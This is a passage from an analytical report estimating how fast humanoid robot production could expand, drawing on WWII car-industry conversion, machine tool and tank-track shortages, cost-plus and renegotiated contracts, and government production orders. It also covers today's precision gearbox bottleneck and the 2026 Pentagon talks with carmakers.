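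Forethought, which presents the work as rough, guesses that such direction could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from office workers who move into manual work after AI takes their jobs. The multiplication is generous. The best firms may produce three times as much as the average partly because they have better machines and already employ the best workers, in which case the first two factors overlap. The third factor adds people without adding skill, so it would increase the demand for training.

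The estimate is based on the existing gap between average and top performers, not on a trial in which AI coached people through manual work. The wartime aircraft plants provide a measured comparison, since engineers there also redesigned the work and directed newcomers through it. Ilzetzki reports a gain of 35 percent, or roughly 250 percent by weight, which is large but well short of the sixfold increase that Forethought's first two factors imply. An AI coach might do better than a 1940s foreman because it could watch every worker all the time, but it would start from factories that already use most of the wartime methods.

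Coaching works only if the coach has the relevant knowledge, and much industrial skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and have never written down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this objection in his debate with Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR. He asks her to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

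Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, since automating such valuable work is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could work out what it had not been taught by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from experiments. Collier asks whether anyone would have the same incentive to train AI for the many less lucrative jobs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to cover those jobs, but that is little help to firms still trying to build the first general-purpose robots.

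Lee's example is a harder case than a robot buildout would be, because robot makers would keep their experienced workers, who could teach others and be filmed. Denain and Rivière also note that reducers need neither clean rooms nor the nanometre tolerances of chips. So decades seems far too long for gearboxes. But the experiments in Cotra's second answer would still take time on a grinding machine and produce scrap, however quickly the AI thinks.

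Lee accepts that AI could one day run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests thousands. He also doubts whether the AI would have the knowledge it needed. For the scarce trades, that depends on what a camera can pick up. An AI watching through a camera can see that an assembler has reached for the wrong screw, but it may not be able to tell how hard a repairer is pressing or what a toolmaker feels when a part is slightly tight.

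A gearbox maker could test this fairly cheaply. It could train two groups of new grinder operators on the same machines and work, one with an AI coach and the other with an experienced operator, and compare how long each group took to produce gears within tolerance.

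## Factories, machine tools and components

American carmakers did much of their war work in factories that had never made a car. According to Wanek, in October 1941 they had scheduled 62 percent of their defence work for new, government-funded plants and 38 percent for converted ones. The converted share probably rose after Pearl Harbor, because before then the firms still wanted their old plants for cars.

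### How much of a car plant could make weapons

Early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant could switch to defence work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the carmakers' own estimates at the low end. The carmakers argued that large weapons needed huge, reinforced buildings, which they rarely had. A tank line also needed a different layout from a car line and far more machine tools.

The carmakers had a motive to underestimate how much of their industry could convert. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later told a Senate committee that they had supplied inaccurate data and that more of it could have converted. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the inaccuracies were deliberate. But the committee noted that the carmakers changed their minds about their plants only after government orders had made car production impossible. So even in hindsight, nobody has a reliable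 figure for how much of the industry could have converted. A carmaker hoping to attract robot investors today might instead overestimate how much of its plant could convert.

Besides trucks and jeeps, converted car plants made parts that other factories assembled into tanks and aircraft. General Motors estimated that two-thirds of its war work was on items it had never made before (Mazzeno, 2021, *American automobile industry in the 1940s*). Its engineers and managers could evidently take on unfamiliar products, whether or not its old buildings suited them.

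The government relied mainly on new plants to build tanks. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the early production effort, doubted that carmakers could adapt their factories to make them. Builders started the Chrysler-run Detroit Tank Arsenal in September 1940 and finished it in April 1941. The arsenal was not fully operational until early 1942, so getting the line to full output took longer than putting up the building. The arsenal and a plant run by Fisher Body together made 35,371 tanks, over 40 percent of the American total.

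### The wait for machine tools

A new or converted building needed machine tools, and in 1940 about 200 small firms, with fewer than 100 employees on average, made most of them. When every arms maker ordered at once, the wait for a tool grew to between six and 12 months. The toolmakers were reluctant to expand because they feared bankruptcy if the orders stopped.

Firms added to the delay by ordering tools late. A manufacturer usually waited until its main contract for a tank or an engine was final before it placed subcontracts for the tools. Many firms ordered a tool only when they already needed it, and then had to wait. Toolmakers could have shortened the wait by building up stock, but they feared that customers would cancel.

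Wartime plants needed large numbers of machine tools. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago, and late in 1943 it still had only three-quarters of them. To start making its first medium tank, the Detroit arsenal needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised fixtures, which hold a part in place while a machine works on it.

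Some of the missing tools sat unused in other factories. Firms hoarded them for future needs or kept them on less urgent work, which hampered officials searching the country for spare machines. The Army's Ordnance Department set up panels in each of its districts to find underused tools.

The government's better remedy was to order tools before anyone had a contract that required them, which let toolmakers start work months earlier. Its Defense Plant Corporation bought machines for a common pool and assigned them to manufacturers as needs arose. It placed its first large order, for $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. Such a pool works best for standard machines, such as a lathe that many factories can use. It would have been less help with the thousands of tools that Ford had to design for one engine.

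### Are modern plants harder to convert?

Some engineers think the simple tools of 1940 made conversion easier than it would be now. *Manufacturing Flexibility in a Crisis* (Fall, 2020) describes Saginaw Steering Gear, a Michigan car-parts maker that switched to machine guns. Its workers clamped parts in plain box-shaped fixtures and drilled them on presses with six or eight spindles. They could swap the fixtures and spindles for a new part and soon learn the new sequence. The gun plant was running within a couple of months and made over 400,000 guns, at about $55 each instead of the $667 in the original contract.

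Fall contrasts this with automated lines that engineers spend months or years designing around one product. He says factories today typically start planning a changeover at least five years ahead. He wrote this as an engineer at Veo Robotics, which had an interest in the argument because it wanted to bring people back into automated work. Even in his account, Saginaw's engineers had to design a new facility for the guns.

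Recent car plant conversions have been faster than his five-year figure suggests. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American assembly plant takes six to 10 months, and cite Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took eight to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. The two figures may not cover the same period, since a firm can plan for years before it stops the old line.

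Louisville, however, switched from one kind of car to another. A robot factory would have little use for a car plant's body-panel presses, welding lines or paint shop. It could keep the building, the power supply, the loading docks and perhaps the workforce. Converting a car plant to robots may therefore be closer to fitting out an empty building than to launching a new car model. Tesla's conversion of a car line to humanoids is a more direct test than Louisville.

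The consultant Byron Winn puts more weight on suppliers. In Manufacturing Business Technology's *Why Automakers Can’t Easily Pivot to Weapons Production* (2026), he grants that individual production lines in modern factories are often more flexible, and that digital models make products quicker to change. But he thinks Ford could agree to build tanks and still be unable to get all the parts. He argues that large firms in the 1940s often controlled production from raw materials to the finished product, whereas today's firms rely on suppliers around the world.

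The wartime firms were less self-sufficient than he suggests. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies were working on the car industry's defence contracts, many of them small component makers. But they were all in the United States, so one government could organise them more easily than a supply chain that crosses borders.

### The Pentagon's approach to GM and Ford

Pentagon officials recently held talks with executives from General Motors, Ford and other manufacturers and asked whether their companies could shift rapidly to defence work, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026). *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push* (Fox Business) reports that they also asked about obstacles to doing so.

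In June 2026 General Motors signed an agreement with Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed, GM announce partnership to bolster production for munitions and more* (2026) reports that the companies were discussing "commonly used parts" and that executives thought it too early to name any product lines. A Lockheed executive said that the two firms' supply chains had a lot in common "once you get down to the component level", according to Axios' *GM, Lockheed Martin to collaborate on weapons production* (2026). Lockheed was investing $9 billion in 20 facilities to triple or quadruple its output within three to four years. So for missiles, the main expansion is at the specialist firm, and the carmaker may help with parts.

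By late November the Pentagon was also discussing drones with the carmakers. Chilton (2026) reports in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* that the companies would make only parts and that nobody had signed a deal. The carmakers worried about low margins, unsteady demand and the effect of weapons work on their reputations. Gomes (2026) reports in *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles* that Ford confirmed it had held talks about military vehicles and other products.

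The slow progress is weak evidence about engineering, because the carmakers have a business to protect and the government is asking rather than ordering, much as in 1940. The choice of work is more informative. Defence officials turned to the carmakers because drone companies couldn't make parts in the numbers the military wanted. Missile makers have a similar problem, since their output often depends on many small suppliers of qualified parts, according to Army Recognition's *General Motors and Lockheed explore missile parts production*. General Motors already makes one complete military product in quantity, a light truck that is the modern equivalent of the jeep.

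### Building times and floor space

If conversion is slow or awkward, a robot maker can build a new plant instead. Estimates from Denain and Rivière show that the time saved by conversion depends mostly on the country.

| Route to a robot factory | Time |
|---|---|
| New plant in China, with urgent demand and ample money | 6–9 months |
| New plant in China, usual pace | 10–12 months |
| New plant in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
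| Refit of an American car assembly plant | 6–10 months |

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Builders took about as long, seven months, on the Detroit Tank Arsenal, so American construction was once about as fast as China's is now, and a determined government might speed it up again. But judging by the arsenal's later history, a plant that has begun trial production may still be most of a year from full output.

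Converting a car plant could save more than a year in the West, but little time in China, where building a new plant is about as quick as converting one. Chinese carmakers can build many more cars than they sell, so the country has something like the unused capacity that the United States had before the war. A robot maker there could take over an idle plant without reducing car production, and might get experienced staff and nearby suppliers with it. It would benefit more from the money saved and the staff than from the time saved.

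Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year converts cars to robots by weight, at nearly 19 robots per car. Denain and Rivière instead compare the estimated output per square foot of car and humanoid factories. Car plants produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. For humanoid factories, they assume that RoboFab will reach 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year in 70,000 square feet, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot. By this measure, a given floor area would make roughly as many robots as cars.

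On that basis, all the world's car plants together would make about 80 million humanoids a year, compared with Todd's 840 million. Converting a tenth of the industry would give 8 million rather than 80 million. RoboFab is a small, early factory that makes only a few hundred robots a year, so its floor space is a poor guide to a mature industry. A humanoid is much smaller than a car, and later plants could well fit in more lines, but they would have to produce about ten times as many robots per square foot to reach Todd's figure.

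At the same density, a smaller buildout would need few plants. One factory the size of Ford's Louisville plant could assemble about 270,000 humanoids a year, and each million cars' worth of idle Chinese capacity would have room for about 900,000. But two Louisville-sized plants would need more precision gearboxes than the world now makes.

### The gearbox shortage

Denain and Rivière estimated world production of each main robot component and divided it by the number used in one humanoid. This gives the maximum number of humanoids that existing production could supply if nobody else bought the part. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. Reducers, the precision gearboxes in the joints, allow the fewest humanoids.

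A motor spins fast but has little turning force, and a joint needs the opposite. Humanoids use three main kinds of reducer to convert one into the other:

- **Planetary.** The motor turns a central gear, which drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring. Because these gears share the load, the design suits joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs.
- **Cycloidal.** An off-centre cam pushes a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins. With each turn of the motor, the disc creeps back by one lobe. These reducers are common in elbows.
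- **Strain wave.** An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 100 teeth, the motor must turn 50 times to turn the joint once. These reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

All three need accurate teeth or lobes, because looseness in a joint causes a position error that grows along the limb. A tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder lets a hand 70 centimetres away move by more than a millimetre.

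The humanoid in the estimate has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million sufficiently precise planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year. Either supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids. The world also makes about 12 million strain wave gears a year, enough for a million humanoids, which implies 12 per robot.

| Component | Humanoids a year that present world output could support |
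|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A ceiling of 500,000 is about ten times the humanoid output projected for 2026, so gearboxes do not yet limit the industry as a whole. If output tripled every year, it would reach that ceiling in a little over two years.

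The real limit could be lower, because other machines need reducers too and more dexterous hands would use more of them. If each of the 570,000 robotic arms made in 2025 has six joints, those arms alone used over three million reducers. Denain and Rivière think designs like Tesla's, with about 50 actuators in each hand, could triple the number per robot. If that applied equally to all three types, the ceiling would fall below 170,000.

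Published figures probably miss some component production. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers demand for robot parts nearly impossible to estimate, partly because robots have no standard list of components. A manufacturer that is short of one type of component can sometimes redesign the robot to do without it.

In a planetary roller screw, a motor turns a threaded shaft and a set of threaded rollers around it, producing a strong push in a straight line. According to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report*, these screws best suit knees and ankles, where loads are heavy and movements short, while rotary reducers dominate in the arms and shoulders. A designer who put roller screws in the legs would need fewer planetary reducers, but would depend on a part that limits production to 1.5 million robots.

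Joint motors also need strong permanent magnets, usually made with rare earths. China makes most of these magnets, so a factory in another country could run short if China restricted exports, even if world supply were sufficient. World supply is probably not the first limit, since the output of servo motors, which already contain magnets, would be enough for 4.5 million humanoids.

### How quickly gearbox output could grow

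Reducers resemble the machine tools of 1940 in that specialised firms make them and robot makers could suddenly want far more of them. The market for one type, strain wave gears, is especially concentrated. The newsletter The Body Problem puts the Harmonic Drive group's share at roughly 85 percent, with factories in Japan, the United States and Germany. That share may not last, because Chinese firms are investing heavily and accepting lower margins.

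Some evidence suggests that Chinese suppliers can expand quickly. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and, by its own forecast, will ship more than a million in 2026. At 22 joints per robot, a million would be enough for about 45,000 humanoids, close to the year's projected world output. However, assembling joints may be easier to scale up than grinding the gears inside them, and price changes suggest that it is. Competition in China has halved the cost of robot hands, but the prices of precision parts have been harder to cut, according to *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026).

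Reducers differ from wartime machine tools in that each robot uses up its own set, whereas the Detroit arsenal could use the same lathe for thousands of tanks. A stockpile of reducers would therefore support only a fixed number of robots. The closer equivalent of a wartime machine tool is the grinding machine in a gearbox factory, which adds to output year after year. Repeating the government's tool pool would mean ordering grinding machines before the gearbox makers had customers for the extra output.

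Tank tracks are a closer wartime match for reducers. In late 1942, when the new tank plants were producing more than ever, a shortage of steel tracks delayed over 10,000 tanks. The following year the plants could have built 7,705 tanks a month but never made more than about 4,000, mainly because the Army had cut its requirements. With more tank factories than it needed, the country closed four of the 16.

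Car-parts plants might help more with reducers than car assembly plants would. Automatic gearboxes contain planetary gears, so their makers already have gear-cutting machines and skilled operators. Robot joints generally need less play than car gearboxes, so these firms would have to buy more precise grinders and test equipment. They would still be closer than assembly plants to being able to make reducers, which are the scarce part. The wartime car plants also contributed to tanks and aircraft largely by making parts.

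Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with firms' existing plans. They think that would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, a rate they consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. With such a surge, they think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They think exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck, and it would probably also require robots with simple hands.

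The upper part of that range would be hard for gearbox makers to reach. If their output had already doubled when the surge came, they would need to raise it another 5- to 15-fold in three years. Spread evenly, output would grow 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year, compared with an average of 2.2-fold for American fighter production. But new component capacity would help little in the first year. If all the growth came in the last two years, output would have to rise 2.2- to 3.9-fold in each. Wartime heavy bomber production grew at about the top rate, but the government bought the manufacturers' tools in advance and took every plane they could build.

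## Contracts that moved the risk to the government

In the summer of 1940 the US government had money for weapons but struggled to get firms to commit to making them. Congress provided $400 million in June for 4,000 military aircraft, yet seven weeks later the secretary of war testified that he had contracts for only 33. Allen's War Production Board study, *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944), attributes the delay partly to undecided policy in Washington and partly to firms' fears about paying for new plants.

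Car sales were recovering, and Wanek notes that the tools, training and factories for defence work would be of little use for making cars after the war. Nobody knew how long the emergency would last or whether the United States would fight. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian think tank, reports that 77 percent of executives in a Fortune survey that October had reservations about rearmament work because they thought Roosevelt's administration was hostile to business.

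### Faster tax deductions

Officials at first expected private investors to pay for the new factories, but the tax rules were one obstacle. A firm normally had to spread the deduction for a factory's cost over the factory's useful life. If orders stopped early, it could deduct the remaining cost only after abandoning the plant, when it might have little profit left to deduct it from. Makers of light armour plate would not start work until the government had settled how fast they could deduct their costs.

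A law of 8 October 1940 let firms deduct the full cost of approved plant over five years, or sooner if the emergency ended. On a $10 million factory with a useful life of 20 years, ordinary deductions over five years would come to $2.5 million, while the new rule allowed all $10 million. At an assumed tax rate of 40 percent, the firm would save $4 million in tax over those five years instead of $1 million.

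If the factory then proved worthless, the firm would still have lost $6 million. Higher taxes moved more of the risk to the government. *World War II offers lessons—and warnings—for the coronavirus fight* (Kahn, 2020) reports that wartime taxes on "excess profits" reached 90 percent in some cases. A firm with enough profit taxed at that rate would have lost only $1 million.

The deduction did not help firms without profits, and it required certificates from several government bodies. By August 1941, a large backlog of applications had built up. According to Allen, public money came to pay for most of the expansion, although officials had hoped to avoid using it on a large scale.

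### Plants owned by the government

The government set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940. Besides running the pool of machine tools, the corporation paid for entire plants, which companies then ran for a fixed fee with almost none of their own money at risk. If orders ended, the government was left with the empty factories. The corporation financed $1.53 billion of projects for the War Department, half of it ($767 million) for plants tied to carmakers.

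Private money played a small part in aircraft production as well. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the American aerospace industry, finds that companies supplied 22 percent of the industry's plant and equipment in the Second World War and the Korean War combined. They paid for a larger share in the Korean War, so their share in the Second World War was presumably below 22 percent.

Magnesium production illustrates the risk to a firm that did invest. *Making "Goop" Out of Lemons* (Wilson, 2011) describes how American output of the light metal, used in aircraft parts and fire bombs, rose from about 12 million pounds in 1940 to 368 million in 1943, more than tripling each year on average. The government owned several of the new plants, but the industrialist Henry Kaiser's Permanente Metals built its own with the help of government loans. By early 1944 the country could make nearly 600 million pounds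 a year, far more than it needed, and officials cut production sharply.

Permanente had also chosen an expensive process and lost so much on magnesium that it stopped selling the plain metal. It recovered by selling a different branch of the military an incendiary bomb filling made from magnesium and asphalt. The firms running government plants had no comparable investment to lose.

Some companies built plants without waiting for guarantees. Dow Chemical went ahead with a giant magnesium plant in Texas early in 1940, before the main mobilisation began. But Dow was already the country's only magnesium producer and had the lowest costs, whereas a carmaker considering tanks had no existing tank business.

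### Fixed prices and cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts

Even with a free factory, a firm could lose money if an unfamiliar product cost more to make than expected. *Renegotiation and Procurement*, a 1943 article by the War Department lawyers Marbury and Bowie, describes pricing in the months after Pearl Harbor as "a game in which all concerned were blindfolded." Contractors asked for high fixed prices to protect themselves, and officials hesitated to agree to prices that might later look outrageous.

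War Department records show how wrong an early price could be. Lloyd's *Pricing in War Contracts* compares three companies that were selling the department the same item for between $52.50 and $58.50 in March 1942. By December the cheapest had cut its price by 26 percent and another by 9 percent, while the third had barely changed its price.

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the maker's approved costs, whatever they turn out to be, and adds a fee agreed in advance, so the two sides don't have to guess the costs beforehand. Congress allowed this form but not the older cost-plus-a-percentage contract, under which a maker earns more by spending more.

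The difference matters most when the customer changes the design. In 1943 Ford needed 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 hours of retooling for a new nose turret on the B-24 bomber. At an assumed $3 an hour, including overheads, that work would have cost about $0.8 million.

Suppose a maker has a contract for 100 aircraft that it expects to build for $20 million, with a profit of $1 million. After 50 aircraft, the customer orders a change of that size. The change also adds $10,000 to the cost of each remaining aircraft, or $0.5 million in all, which brings the total cost to $21.3 million. The table compares the two contracts, assuming that neither side can reopen the fixed price. The last row shows the result if there is no redesign and the maker learns to build the aircraft for 10 percent less than it expected.

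| | Total cost | Maker's profit, fixed price | Maker's profit, cost-plus-fixed-fee | Government pays, fixed price | Government pays, cost-plus-fixed-fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $20.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m | $21.0m | $21.0m |
| Redesign halfway | $21.3m | –$0.3m | $1.0m | $21.0m | $22.3m |
| Costs fall 10 percent | $18.0m | $3.0m | $1.0m | $21.0m | $19.0m |

Under the fixed price, the redesign turns the maker's profit into a loss, so it has good reason to resist the change or argue about who should pay for it. Under cost-plus-fixed-fee, it can start retooling at once. But it earns nothing extra by cutting costs, whereas under the fixed price it would keep the whole $2 million.

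### How common these contracts were and what they wasted

The government often used cost-plus contracts, especially for new and complicated weapons, but the common claim in popular accounts that most wartime contracts were cost-plus needs better evidence. Kahn attributes this claim to Mark Wilson, the historian of the magnesium industry, but gives no percentage. Marbury and Bowie write only that the form "threatened to become widespread" early in 1942, and that officials therefore looked for a substitute. Both accounts could be true if, for example, cost-plus contracts became more common later or covered the largest orders.

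Critics at the time blamed these contracts for waste. Marbury and Bowie list two main objections: contractors had no incentive to control costs, and the government needed a great deal of auditing to protect itself. Wanek adds that the Army's more flexible contracts let companies inflate their cost estimates.

One defence was that in a war, output matters more than money. A British parliamentary committee quoted by Lloyd rejected this argument, saying that a factory with needlessly high costs usually also uses too many workers and too much material. American factories were short of both in 1943, so one plant's waste could reduce another's output.

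Nobody seems to have measured the waste well, even decades later. In the 1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, claimed to save ten cents on every dollar he moved from cost-plus-fixed-fee to other contracts. Belden (1969), in *Defense Procurement Outcomes in the Incentive Contract Environment*, finds no known basis for the figure. When a congressman told a defence official that he couldn't prove the saving, the official replied that nobody could prove or disprove it.

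### Taking back excess profits

Fixed-price contracts had the opposite problem, as in the last row of the table. Early in 1942, some turned out to yield very large profits. The War Department first responded by setting a provisional price, letting the maker produce a trial batch, and then settling the final price based on actual costs. A maker that cut its costs after that could keep the savings.

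In March the House of Representatives voted 70 to 8 for a stricter rule that would limit profits on military contracts to 6 percent. The military departments objected, and in April Congress instead passed a law on renegotiation, in which officials reviewed a contract's price after work had begun and recovered any profit they judged excessive. The law required a renegotiation clause in every contract worth more than $100,000. Officials could recover profits the government had already paid out, and they could reopen a contract until three years after the war.

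Renegotiation made it safer for officials to sign contracts quickly, because they could correct a bad price later. It also weakened the incentive to be efficient, since a maker that cut its costs might have to hand back the savings. Renegotiation, fixed fees and high taxes together limited what a war contractor could gain. Firms therefore had little reason to risk much of their own money, so the government had to bear most of the possible losses.

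### Missiles and shells since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments have urgently needed more arms but have taken on only part of the risk of expanding production. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) reports that the United States had invested $5.3 billion in expanding ammunition and missile production by September 2024. Arms makers are still reluctant to build spare capacity without firm orders, because military orders tend to come in bursts, and companies struggle to keep their workers and maintain their equipment between bursts.

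By the end of May 2022, officials had placed a $624 million order for Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, less than a month after receiving the money. But the United States had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. Parts of the missile's seeker were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The manufacturer first expected to resume production in 2023, but later estimates put the first deliveries from that order in mid-2026 at the earliest.

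In early 2022, the maker of the Javelin anti-tank missile said it aimed to double production, possibly within a couple of years. By 2024 output had risen by 14 percent. Over the same period, production of the PAC-3 MSE, a more complicated missile used as an interceptor in the Patriot air defence system, doubled. Loidolt compares four weapons, including these two and a guided artillery rocket, and concludes that orders and investment from before Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain the differences. Four weapons are a small sample, but simplicity of design can't easily explain why production of Patriot interceptors doubled.

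Artillery shells are much simpler than any of these, yet Denain and Rivière estimate that shell production has grown only about 1.7-fold a year since the invasion. Production of American fighters and tanks grew faster in the early 1940s, when the government owned many of the plants and bought nearly everything they made.

### Who would carry the risk of a robot factory

Robot makers face no wartime limit on profits, so private investors might accept risks that war contractors refused. Suppose a factory loses its owner an amount L if robots fail to sell and earns a profit of G if they succeed. Ignoring the time value of money, building it is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

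L / (L + G)

An owner who could resell a $100 million factory for only $20 million would lose $80 million if the venture failed. To break even on average, the owner would need an 89 percent chance of success if the profit were a contractor's modest $10 million, but only a 21 percent chance if it were $300 million. A government that wants robots might therefore need to do less than Washington did in 1940, if it lets makers keep their profits.

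Profits that large are possible if robots become capable and their labour is as cheap as Todd expects. Even the $100,000 humanoid of early 2025 might have sold well if it could have done the work. Assuming, as Todd does, a three-year life and high maintenance costs, it would cost about $8 an hour if it worked around the clock, and about $33 an hour if it worked 2,000 hours a year, roughly one human shift. Todd thinks running the AI might at first add up to $10 an hour. An early robot could therefore be a bargain for a factory running day and night but a poor purchase for a business open eight hours a day.

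Carmakers in 1940 worried about how long demand for tanks would last. While robots remain unproven, their makers have a worse problem, because they do not know whether large-scale demand will begin. Todd expects weak sales if robots perform poorly, although he thinks less dexterous machines could still be useful in warehouses. He adds that some employers may insist on better-than-human performance and that a public backlash could lead to bans on some uses.

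If a robot failed, the building and standard machine tools would keep some value. Moulds, jigs and test rigs made for that design might be nearly worthless, even if the robot failed only because a competitor had released a better one. Like the fixed-price maker in the table, a company selling robots on the open market also has to pay for redesigns itself. IDA, an American defence research institute, considers fixed-price contracts most suitable for series production of weapons with a stable design, and few humanoids have a stable design yet.

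Component suppliers are likely to be more cautious than robot companies. A gearbox maker would lose as much as anyone if its new grinding machines stood idle, but would probably earn only an ordinary profit if robots succeeded. If it stood to lose $80 million or gain $30 million, it would need to be 73 percent sure that robots would succeed before it invested. Investors might pay for a dozen robot factories and find that nobody had built enough gearbox capacity to supply them.

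A robot company could solve this by acting as a private Defense Plant Corporation. It could buy the grinding machines, lease them to the gearbox maker and promise to purchase a minimum number of gearboxes for several years. For designs that are still changing, it could use the incentive contract that the US Navy introduced in 1942. *The Jetmakers* explains that under this contract the buyer and the maker shared any savings or extra costs up to a limit, and the maker paid all costs above it.

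If a robot start-up made such a promise and then failed, it might be unable to keep it, leaving the supplier with the idle machines it had feared. A government's guarantee would be safer, and Loidolt's findings suggest that it would help most if the orders came before demand surged.

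## Government orders that stopped civilian production and allocated materials

Safer contracts gave carmakers a reason to accept war work but not to stop making cars. They sold 3.8 million cars in 1941, slightly more than in 1940, even though the government was by then paying for war plants. At first, 8 percent of their workers moved to defence jobs. Moving most of the workforce required government orders, and officials needed more than a year and a half to get the authority to issue them.

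### From advice to orders

The Army's interwar planners wanted one powerful agency to run the economy in wartime. Roosevelt rejected their plan in 1939 because, as Wanek explains, he was unwilling to hand over control of the economy or take the political blame for peacetime controls. In 1940 he revived an advisory commission from the First World War and staffed it mostly with business executives, including Knudsen of General Motors. The commission could ask firms to cooperate. Its successor, the Office of Production Management, started work in January 1941 but did not get the power to allocate materials to private industry until eight months later.

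Knudsen negotiated the first cut in car production. In April 1941 he proposed that carmakers reduce output by 20 percent for six months starting in August, and they largely agreed. The terms were easy because the cut was measured against the record output of the previous 12 months and the firms would lose few sales. The three largest companies accepted a cut of 21.5 percent, medium-sized ones accepted 15 percent, and the smallest were exempt.

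A rival agency, which oversaw prices and civilian supply, thought this was too little and announced a compulsory 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much argument between the agencies, Knudsen announced a compulsory 43 percent cut for the year starting in August 1941. Officials had some reason to hesitate, because they feared that car workers would lose their jobs before the war plants were ready to hire them, and they did not yet know how much equipment the military needed.

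After Pearl Harbor, Congress gave Roosevelt broad powers, and the new War Production Board ended car production early in 1942. The industry's defence work grew by 46 percent in the next two months. Other civilian industries received similar orders. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the wartime agencies, counts about 350 orders that limited or banned particular goods, and about 400 more that banned scarce materials from uses such as chrome trim on cars. The Board issued most of these orders in 1942.

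### What a halt frees and what it takes away

The halt freed materials as well as factory space and workers. In 1940 carmakers used more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. Rubber became the most urgent of these after Japan cut off over 90 percent of American rubber imports. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, reports that in July 1942 the country expected to have 631,000 tons of natural rubber to last until 1944 but needed 842,000 tons, even without any new tyres for private cars.

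The halt also stopped the carmakers' booming car business, so by February 1942 their alternative to building tanks was an idle factory. Because the order applied to the whole industry, no firm lost customers to a rival by converting first.

The halt's contribution to the rise in output is hard to isolate because much else happened at the same time. Congress, for example, provided almost $100 billion for the war in the six months after Pearl Harbor. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, tested monthly munitions output for sudden changes in growth and found that most categories sped up in January 1942. In their main test, they found no such change in combat and motor vehicles, the category closest to the car industry's own work. They suggest that this is because the military could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines.

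The car industry is better evidence of the orders' effect. After a year and a half of persuasion and partial cuts, it was still selling record numbers of cars. Within six months of the final order, almost all of it was doing war work. Some of that shift would have happened anyway, because plants the government had paid for in 1940 and 1941, such as the Detroit Tank Arsenal, were just reaching full operation.

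### Dividing up the steel

Even with civilian production stopped, officials had to decide which war factories got steel. They first gave each contract a priority rating, from A-1 at the top down through the Bs and Cs, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor could apply its rating to orders for any material it thought it needed.

A priority system works only while few orders have the top rating. Officials could avoid blame for delays by rating every contract A-1, and contractors had the same temptation when they rated their subcontracts. Officials then had to add AA and AAA ratings to rank the most urgent orders. In the first half of 1942 the military placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. The ratings entitled firms to more metal than existed, so a high rating no longer guaranteed a firm its metal,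 and people at the time called it a "hunting license".

The Board next tried to ration materials to each factory directly. Under the Production Requirements Plan, a manufacturer listed its orders, its stocks and the metals it needed for the next quarter. The Board added up the requests, compared them with the national supply and told each plant how much it could buy. The plan revealed large hidden stocks, but it asked a great deal of everyone involved. Component makers often did not know which weapons their parts would end up in. Critics pointed out that if the Board lost one firm's forms, it might shut down the only maker of a vital part. (The official history is inconsistent about its reach, giving about 30,000 plants from the third quarter of 1942 in one chapter and about 10,000 from October in another.)

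The Controlled Materials Plan replaced it in 1943. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the military's priorities office, limited the plan to steel, copper and aluminium. He expected firms that could not get these metals to order less of everything else too. The Board divided each metal among "claimant agencies", such as the War Department and the Navy, which then divided their shares among their contractors. There were seven agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted 14 by that summer.

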